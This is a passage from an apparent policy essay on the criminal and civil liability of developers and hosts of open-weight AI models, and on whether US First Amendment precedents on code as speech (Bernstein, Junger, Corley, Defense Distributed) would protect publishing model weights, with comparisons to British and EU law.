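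Suppose an American developer publishes the weights of a model as capable as K3, and a gang she has never heard of uses it to hack a hospital. Under American law, she would be an accomplice only if she meant to help with the crime, and a conspirator only if she agreed to it. Knowing that some stranger would probably misuse the model is not enough for either.

Prosecutors would also lack the kind of evidence that hurt Storm. He learned of specific thefts while he was still paying for infrastructure, so prosecutors could argue that he should have stopped. A developer who learns of the hospital attack cannot stop the gang, because it runs its own copy of the model. Her next release would carry more legal risk. If she had read police reports about how criminals used the first model and then published a better one with the same weaknesses, a prosecutor could show that she knew criminals were likely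 to misuse it, though not that she wanted them to.

The judges in Pertsev's case might be harder on a developer who publishes weights, because they could say that she chose to give up control, just as he did. But they also decided that Tornado Cash was not a legitimate tool, since all it did was hide the trail of money. A court could hardly say that of a model people mostly use to write software and summarise documents.

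Britain already has an offence that comes closer. The Computer Misuse Act makes it a crime to supply a program or data believing that it is likely to be used for hacking, with a maximum sentence of two years. Weights are data, and the developer of a model that is good at hacking could well believe that somebody will use it that way. Under their guidance, prosecutors should consider whether a tool has widespread legitimate uses, which protects the makers of ordinary security software and would probably protect the model's developer too.

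She might be sued even if nobody could prosecute her. An EU directive that applies to new products from 9 December 2026 makes manufacturers pay for injuries caused by defective software, including AI. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A university's model would probably qualify, but Moonshot charges large hosts for using K3, so its claim to the exemption would be weaker.

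A company that hosts the model is in a different position because it has continuing customers and can cut them off. If police told a host that one of its customers was attacking hospitals and it kept serving him, prosecutors might be able to charge it with aiding his crimes. They would still have to prove that the host meant to help. They would not have to prove this against a money transmitter, which commits a crime simply by moving money it knows came from crime. No American law similarly makes it a crime to run a model for a known criminal.

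Profit alone would not show that a developer knew about a user's crimes. Moonshot gets a share of what Amazon earns from K3, but Amazon deals with the customers, so Moonshot can earn money from a criminal's requests without learning anything about him. The Samourai founders' fees mattered because the founders also knew that some of the money came from crime and had asked for more of it.

Someone who adapts a model for crime is the easiest to prosecute. If a programmer trains an open model to write convincing fraud emails and sells it on a criminal forum, his advertisements show his intent, as Hill's did. Ordinary fraud and conspiracy laws already cover him, and like Britain's offence on abuse-image generators, they would not apply to the developer of the original model. Buyers would still have their copies after a prosecution, but the programmer could no longer improve the adapted model or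 sell it to others.

Congress could regulate hosts, the companies that run models for the public, much as it regulates money transmitters. Hosts would have to register and check who their large customers are, and would commit a crime if they kept serving someone they knew was using a model for serious crimes. This law would be harder to apply than the rules on money transmission, because hosts have less evidence of what their customers are doing. An exchange can often tell that a deposit of bitcoin was stolen, since anyone can trace it on the blockchain. A request to find the flaws in a program looks the same whether it comes from the program's owner or an attacker. Most hosts would therefore learn of a crime only when somebody told them, and punishing them for failing to recognise criminal requests would lead them to refuse ordinary security work.

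People who only publish weights have no customers to check, so a law aimed at them would have to punish the release itself or require tests and official approval beforehand. A criminal penalty would deter American companies far more than Moonshot, which is based in China. An American developer charged under the law would argue that the government was punishing her for speech.

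## Code as speech: from encryption cases to model weights

The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech". If publishing a model's weights is speech, a law requiring developers to get permission before publishing would have to pass one of the strictest tests in American law. No court has ruled on whether publishing weights is speech. The closest precedents concern encryption programs, software for unlocking DVDs and files for 3D-printing guns, and they protect developers less than the slogan "code is speech" suggests.

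### How courts review limits on speech

A court has to decide whether the First Amendment covers an activity at all. If it does, the government may still restrict the activity, but it has to justify the restriction. How good the justification must be depends on the kind of law:

| What the law does | What the government must show | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Restricts conduct that is not speech | A reasonable link to a legitimate aim | A speed limit |
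| Restricts what something does, with a side effect on expression | An important aim unrelated to suppressing ideas, and little more burden on speech than the aim needs (intermediate scrutiny) | A ban on burning draft cards |
| Restricts speech because of its content | A compelling aim and a narrowly tailored rule (strict scrutiny) | A ban on selling violent video games to children |
| Requires permission to publish | A very strong reason, or at least strict limits on the officials who decide | Film censorship |

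The draft-card case, *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), shows how intermediate scrutiny works. David O'Brien burned his card to protest the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction because the government needed the cards to run the draft, whatever people meant by burning them. A government that restricts weights would similarly argue that it is regulating what a model can do, not any message.

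A prior restraint is a rule that forbids publication in advance or requires official permission for it. Courts distrust such rules because an official can silence someone by failing to answer, before any court has heard the case. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. A rare exception came in 1979, when a federal judge barred a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The order lasted about six months, until the government dropped the case after a newspaper published much the same information.

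Stopping a release is the most effective way to control model weights, because nobody can recall the files afterwards. But if weights are speech, it is also the method that courts are least likely to allow.

### The encryption cases

For much of the 1990s, American law classed strong encryption software as a munition. Anyone who wanted to export it, or post it online where foreigners could download it, needed a licence.

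Philip Karn, an engineer, tested the export rules in 1994 with *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook that prints the source code (the human-readable text) of several encryption programs. The State Department let him export the book but not a floppy disk of the same code. In 1996 a federal judge in Washington upheld that decision. He assumed for the sake of argument that the code was speech, but found that the government was concerned with what the disk could do on a foreigner's computer. An appeals court sent the case back in 1997 because the rules had changed, without deciding whether the judge was right.

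Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, did better with his own encryption program, Snuffle. The State Department refused to let him publish the program or his paper about it, according to *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024). Bernstein sued, and in May 1999 two of three judges on the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled in his favour. They found that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas, much as economists use graphs, and that the licensing rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion and no firm deadline.

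*Bernstein v. Department of Justice* is narrower than its reputation. The judges considered source code as cryptographers used it, and gave no opinion on object code, the version a computer runs. The opinion lasted less than five months. In September 1999 the Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear the case before more judges and withdrew the opinion, so no court has to follow it. Rozenshtein writes that the State Department then settled, while an appeals court later described the rehearing as moot. Either way, the larger group of judges never ruled, and a district judge dismissed what was left of the case in 2003.

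Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show how computers work. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. The court compared code to a musical score, which most people also can't read. But it applied intermediate scrutiny and sent the case back without deciding whether the encryption export rules met that standard.

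The court's reasoning would protect far too much. Rozenshtein quotes the law professor Orin Kerr's reply that everything communicates information about itself. Giving someone a padlock to take apart is the best way to explain how it works, and robbing a bank is the best lesson in how to rob one, but this does not make a padlock or a robbery speech.

### DVDs and printed guns

Eric Corley, who published a hacker magazine, posted a program that removes the copy protection from DVDs. Film studios sued him under a 1998 copyright law that bans distributing such tools. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit accepted that source code and object code can be speech when one programmer uses them to inform another. It still upheld the order against him. The law applied because the program could make a computer decrypt a film, and the judges held that this ability was not speech.

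The longest fight is over computer files for making guns. In May 2013 the State Department told Defense Distributed, a Texas company, to take down its files for the Liberator, a plastic pistol that anyone with a 3D printer can make. People had already downloaded them about 100,000 times, and copies remained on file-sharing sites. The company sued in 2015, and the federal government settled in 2018.

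New Jersey's attorney general then sent the company a cease-and-desist letter, and the state's legislature made it a crime to give such files to anyone in the state who is not a licensed gun manufacturer (*Is Code Protected Speech?*, 2026). The company now screens its visitors and turns away unlicensed New Jersey residents. It also challenged the law in court.

On 12 February 2026 the Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, ruled against Defense Distributed. Judge Krause (2026), in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, wrote that the First Amendment can cover code, but not "purely functional code" that nobody uses, or intends to use, to express anything. Anyone claiming protection must show how people use the particular code to communicate. Under the ruling, courts should consider the code's technical nature, how people use it, who is communicating with whom and why, and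 what the code communicates.

Krause rejected the comparison with music because a score cannot make anything happen just by being written. She compared code instead to navigation charts, which other courts have treated as products even though they contain information. She also noted that a law against distributing ransomware does not automatically violate the First Amendment. That reasoning would help a government that wanted to restrict a model because of its hacking ability.

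The company lost mainly because its complaint listed file types without explaining what each one did, and it declined the trial judge's offer to let it add detail. The Third Circuit therefore never decided which level of scrutiny applies or whether New Jersey's law is a prior restraint. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) points out that the ruling is also useful to technology companies because it confirms that expressive code can get protection.

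Defense Distributed has asked the Supreme Court to review the case. *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, by its lawyers Blackman and Flores (2026), argues that the Third Circuit considered the code's function too early. Under *Junger*, code that communicates counts as speech, and the government must then justify its rule by pointing to what the code does. Under Krause's test, a publisher can lose before the government has to justify anything. The difference could matter a great deal for model weights, because a developer who cannot show that the weights express something would never get to question the government's evidence of danger.

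The docket for the Supreme Court's *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026) shows that New Jersey at first declined to respond to the petition. The Court asked it to respond on 24 September, which suggests that at least one justice was interested. New Jersey filed its opposition on 25 November, and by 2 December the Court had not said whether it would hear the case. The petition also raises a dispute over whether the case belongs in Texas or New Jersey, so the Court could hear the case and decide only that.

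### What the courts have actually settled

*The Open-Weight Paradox* repeats a common claim, that courts have "consistently held" computer code to be protected speech, so that a prior restraint on publishing it faces strict scrutiny. The record is much more mixed:

| Case | Was the code speech? | What happened to the restriction |
|---|---|---|
| *Karn* (1996) | The judge assumed so | Upheld |
| *Bernstein* (1999) | Yes, source code as cryptographers used it | Struck down, but the court withdrew its opinion |
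| *Junger* (2000) | Yes, source code | Left undecided |
| *Corley* (2001) | Yes, between programmers | Upheld |
| *Defense Distributed* (2026) | It depends on how people use it | Still in force |

None of the surviving appeals rulings in these five cases struck down a restriction on publishing code. The courts in *Junger* and *Corley* both chose intermediate scrutiny. Blackman and Flores describe a broad consensus among appeals courts that code that communicates is speech. They cite a 2022 decision from Washington that says so, but acknowledge that nobody disputed the point in that case.

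Two weeks after the Third Circuit's ruling, a federal judge in Florida called its test persuasive and used it to deny temporary relief in another dispute over code, according to the petition.

### How the encryption controls ended

The government gave up most of its encryption controls in January 2000, although no final court ruling required it to. The Ninth Circuit's decision in *Bernstein* had put pressure on officials, who announced the change four months later. But the government was about to get a second hearing and had already won *Karn*, so it could have kept fighting in court.

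Commercial pressure was probably more important. Programs for export could generally use keys of only 40 bits, which allows about 1.1 trillion possible keys. In 1995 a French researcher broke one in eight days using spare computers. Foreign customers had little reason to buy such weak products when they could get stronger ones elsewhere. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States. American software companies complained that they were losing sales, and online shopping needed secure payments. More than half of the House of Representatives co-sponsored a bill to relax the controls.

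The rules were also easy to get around. They did not cover printed books, so supporters of PGP, an email encryption program, published its source code on paper, shipped the books to Europe and scanned them there. K3's weights could not be moved this way, because they would fill 560 million pages at 5,000 numbers a page. They also don't need to be, since the files are already on servers in China.

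Under the new rules, Americans could post encryption source code online if they sent the government a copy or the web address. Foreign developers already publish strong models, which weakens the case for controlling weights just as foreign encryption weakened the case for controlling encryption. But publishers of weights have less political support than publishers of encryption had. In the 1990s nearly the whole American software industry wanted to export strong encryption, whereas the companies with the best American models today keep their weights closed and would lose little if Congress restricted open ones.

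### Speech claims in the Tornado Cash cases

Developers of cryptocurrency software have had little success with the speech argument. Before his trial, Roman Storm asked the court to dismiss the charges, arguing in part that they punished him for writing code. Judge Failla refused in September 2024. She accepted that code can be expressive, but not that the First Amendment protects what it does when it runs. She also thought the laws would pass intermediate scrutiny, because they target money laundering and sanctions evasion regardless of what a programmer wants to say. *Corley* is binding in her court, so the result was not surprising.

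The users who challenged the Tornado Cash sanctions argued that they needed the mixer to donate anonymously to political causes. The trial judge in Texas ruled that they could still donate, and that the First Amendment did not entitle them to a particular service to do so. The appeals court later ruled that the contracts could not be sanctioned because they were not property, so it did not need to decide the speech claim.

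The free-speech argument had more success outside court. After GitHub removed the Tornado Cash code, Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, put it back online for teaching with EFF's support, and Treasury guidance then allowed such publication. In these cases, governments have had a strong legal basis for restricting the running or use of a service, but have been more cautious about restricting publication, which is what a rule on releasing model weights would do.

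### The case against treating weights as speech

Rozenshtein thinks weights are clearly more functional than expressive. A Python programmer can read a short program and see the idea in it, but even an expert learns nothing about what a model can do from reading its weights. K3 has 2.8 trillion of them, which would take almost 89,000 years to read at one per second. In his view, weights are mainly instructions for a machine, so they resemble object code more than source code.

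He and two co-authors expanded the argument in *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, a Lawfare article defending California's bill SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of very large models to rule out certain catastrophic abilities or take precautions that would probably be impossible after publishing the weights. The governor vetoed it in September 2024. The article argues that no human writes a model's weights, and that the bill would have restricted weights for what they do rather than for anything they express.

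*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark, 2025), supervised by Aaron Scher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reaches a similar but more cautious conclusion. The First Amendment may give some protection to a model's algorithms or outputs, but this would not rule out regulation. The paper adds that a government that licensed models would have to follow the ordinary rules for agencies. The government would also have to define when a developer acquires a legal interest in a model, because the Constitution requires a fair procedure before the state takes such an interest away.

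Applied to K3, Krause's considerations mostly favour the government:

| What a court would consider | Kimi K3's weights |
|---|---|
| Technical nature | Numbers that nobody can read as text |
| Use | Most people load them to run the model, and some researchers study them |
| Who communicates with whom | Usually a developer supplies a machine, but researchers also share models with each other |
| Purpose | To carry out tasks, many of which involve writing |
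| Message | None that a person can read in the numbers, though training shapes the views in the answers |

The entry about researchers gives a developer the best argument. People who study how models work need the weights to check claims and build on them, just as Bernstein's colleagues needed Snuffle. Rozenshtein notes that the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, led comments warning the government that export controls on weights might hinder scientific dialogue. The group's own submission, CDT (2024), adds that officials may have to tailor their policies on open models to the First Amendment. A university laboratory that publishes a small model with a paper about it would have a much stronger claim than Amazon has for Ergo.

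### The case for strict scrutiny

Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, replies that critics confuse a program with its data. Paradis argues that the code that runs a model is a set of instructions, which governments can regulate fairly easily, while the weights are data encoding a huge collection of human speech that the developer chose. In 2024 the Supreme Court said that presenting a "curated compilation" of other people's speech is expressive, even when algorithms do the curating. Paradis concludes that a law aimed at the size, development or distribution of language models should face strict scrutiny.

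He does not think it matters that people cannot read weights. People also need a machine to read the pits on a CD or the bits of a digital photograph, and both can hold protected speech. Training choices also affect what a model says. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would answer differently from one trained only on MSNBC's. Chinese regulators check training data and responses for political reasons.

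The comparison with a CD is only partly convincing, because a CD player reproduces the song that the musician recorded, while K3 produces text that nobody at Moonshot wrote or foresaw. Paradis admits that language models compress their sources far more than a recording does and generally don't convey particular ideas, but says this isn't decisive under existing law. His argument fits some abilities better than others. What a model writes about politics may well reflect its developer's choices about text. Much of its skill at hacking probably comes from reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever works. A law that restricted only that skill would have little to do with anyone's editorial judgement.

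Others base their case on what models produce. *AI and the First Amendment* (Barthold, 2026) argues that AI speech is speech and that protecting it is better than letting the government decide which answers a model may give. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) relies on the public's right to information and the developer's right to editorial control. *The Right to Code and Share Arms* (Blackman, 2020) made a related argument about gun files, citing a 2011 case in which the Supreme Court said that creating and sharing information is speech. Krause rejected that reading because the decision was based on Vermont's attempt to suppress drug companies' marketing.

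Salib, a law professor, takes a middle position on whether the First Amendment protects AI outputs. He argues that a chatbot's answer is not its user's speech, just as another person's answer would not be, and that it does not express its creators' thoughts. But the First Amendment also gives some protection to tools for speaking and listening, such as loudspeakers. Paper and ink are not speech, yet in 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on them that fell on a few large newspapers. Rozenshtein accepts similar protection for software. He argues that the government could not ban a video game by calling its object code functional, and that a limit on weights might violate users' rights if it stopped them from using models. He thinks this rarely matters, since most people use hosted models and don't need the weights.

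The argument from tools seems the most persuasive. Courts would only have to decide whether a rule does too much damage to people's ability to write, read and learn, not whether 2.8 trillion numbers are a message. They would then probably apply intermediate scrutiny to a rule based on a model's hacking ability, but a rule based on its political answers would get strict scrutiny and almost certainly fail.

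Even intermediate scrutiny requires the government to show some evidence that the harm is real and that the rule will reduce it, as the Supreme Court held in cases about cable television. Blocking Ergo's release on security grounds would have been hard to defend under this test, because anyone could already download the stronger Kimi K3.1 Pro. Restrictions that are easy to avoid are therefore less likely to survive a court challenge.

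### A licence with safeguards

*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, October 2026) proposes a way to legislate while it is still unclear whether weights are speech. It argues that any system for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections anyway. The system would then have a chance of surviving if courts later decide that weights are speech, and developers would have had a fairer procedure even if courts decide otherwise.

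Existing law suggests what such protections could be. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) concerned a cinema manager who showed a film without submitting it to the state's censors. The Supreme Court held that a censor must decide quickly and prove that the film is unprotected, and that a court must promptly review any ban. Later cases also required clear standards, so that officials cannot refuse a permit because they dislike the applicant.

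For weights, the law could name the dangerous abilities and the tests for them, and give the agency perhaps 30 days to act. If the agency did nothing, the developer could publish. To block a release for longer, the agency would have to take its test results to court. Under the Senate's draft bill, the government could instead impose a block first, and the developer would have to start a court case to challenge it.

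These safeguards have drawbacks. A deadline that protects developers would sometimes force the government to allow a model's release before it had finished testing. The British and American institutes took only a week to publish their preliminary tests of K3, but a rare or well-hidden ability could take months to find. The government might also have to reveal in court how it tests for dangerous abilities, though a judge could examine the most sensitive evidence in private.

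### Four kinds of restriction

Requiring a licence to release weights carries the greatest constitutional risk, because a court might treat the requirement as a prior restraint. A narrow requirement that covers only models above a danger threshold could well survive, especially with Vagle's protections. A general ban on publishing weights would probably be struck down, since it would stop universities from sharing harmless models. The Lawfare article on SB 1047 concedes that even a rule that courts review leniently could fail if officials rejected safety certificates without reading them or set standards that no model could meet.

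Americans who want Moonshot's models could bring a First Amendment challenge to a ban on receiving them, but Moonshot itself could not, because foreign organisations abroad have no First Amendment rights. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office before it would deliver "communist political propaganda" from abroad. An American researcher could argue that a ban on receiving K3 similarly restricts what she may read and study.

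A ban on hosting is easier to defend because it restricts a commercial service and customers can still write and research with other models. When the Supreme Court upheld the law against TikTok in January 2025, it applied intermediate scrutiny and relied on the risk that China would collect data on 170 million American users. That reasoning applies to Moonshot's own website, but Amazon can run K3 on its servers without sending anything to China, so the government would have to show some other danger, such as hidden flaws in the code the model writes. If officials said they wanted to keep Chinese propaganda out of American chatbots, the ban would be based on content and would face strict scrutiny.

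A ban on commercial use would rarely restrict speech in cases like an insurer using K3 to sort claims or a factory using it to schedule repairs. But it would also cover newspapers, publishers and film studios, which would use K3 to produce protected work. Congress could reduce the legal risk by exempting them, although favouring some kinds of speakers can itself raise a First Amendment problem. Vermont lost its 2011 case partly because its law let researchers use information about doctors' prescriptions but barred drug marketers from using it.

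A ban on private possession would probably be the hardest of the four to justify under intermediate scrutiny. It would cover researchers who study K3 offline and novelists who draft with it, to stop a much smaller number of criminals. Courts also tend to protect what people keep at home. In 1969 the Supreme Court held that a state could not punish a man for privately possessing obscene films. In 2025 a federal judge in Wisconsin relied on that decision to dismiss a charge of possessing obscene AI-generated images of children, and prosecutors appealed. The Supreme Court has allowed states to ban possession of abuse images of real children, so an American version of Britain's offence on abuse-image generators might survive if it covered only models adapted to make such images. No such precedent would support a ban on possessing a general-purpose model.

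### Britain and the European Union

These limits apply only to American governments. The European Convention on Human Rights, which binds Britain, and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also protect the freedom to receive and share information. But both allow restrictions that have a basis in law, pursue an accepted aim such as preventing crime, and are proportionate to that aim. European judges examine prior restraints especially closely but do not presume them invalid. A court in Britain or the EU could accept that publishing weights is expression and still uphold a licensing requirement, if the danger were serious and the rule no wider than necessary.

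British courts also have less power over legislation than the EU's Court of Justice, which can annul an EU law that violates the Charter. A British judge who found that a possession ban violated the Convention could only declare it incompatible, and the ban would stay in force until Parliament or ministers changed it.
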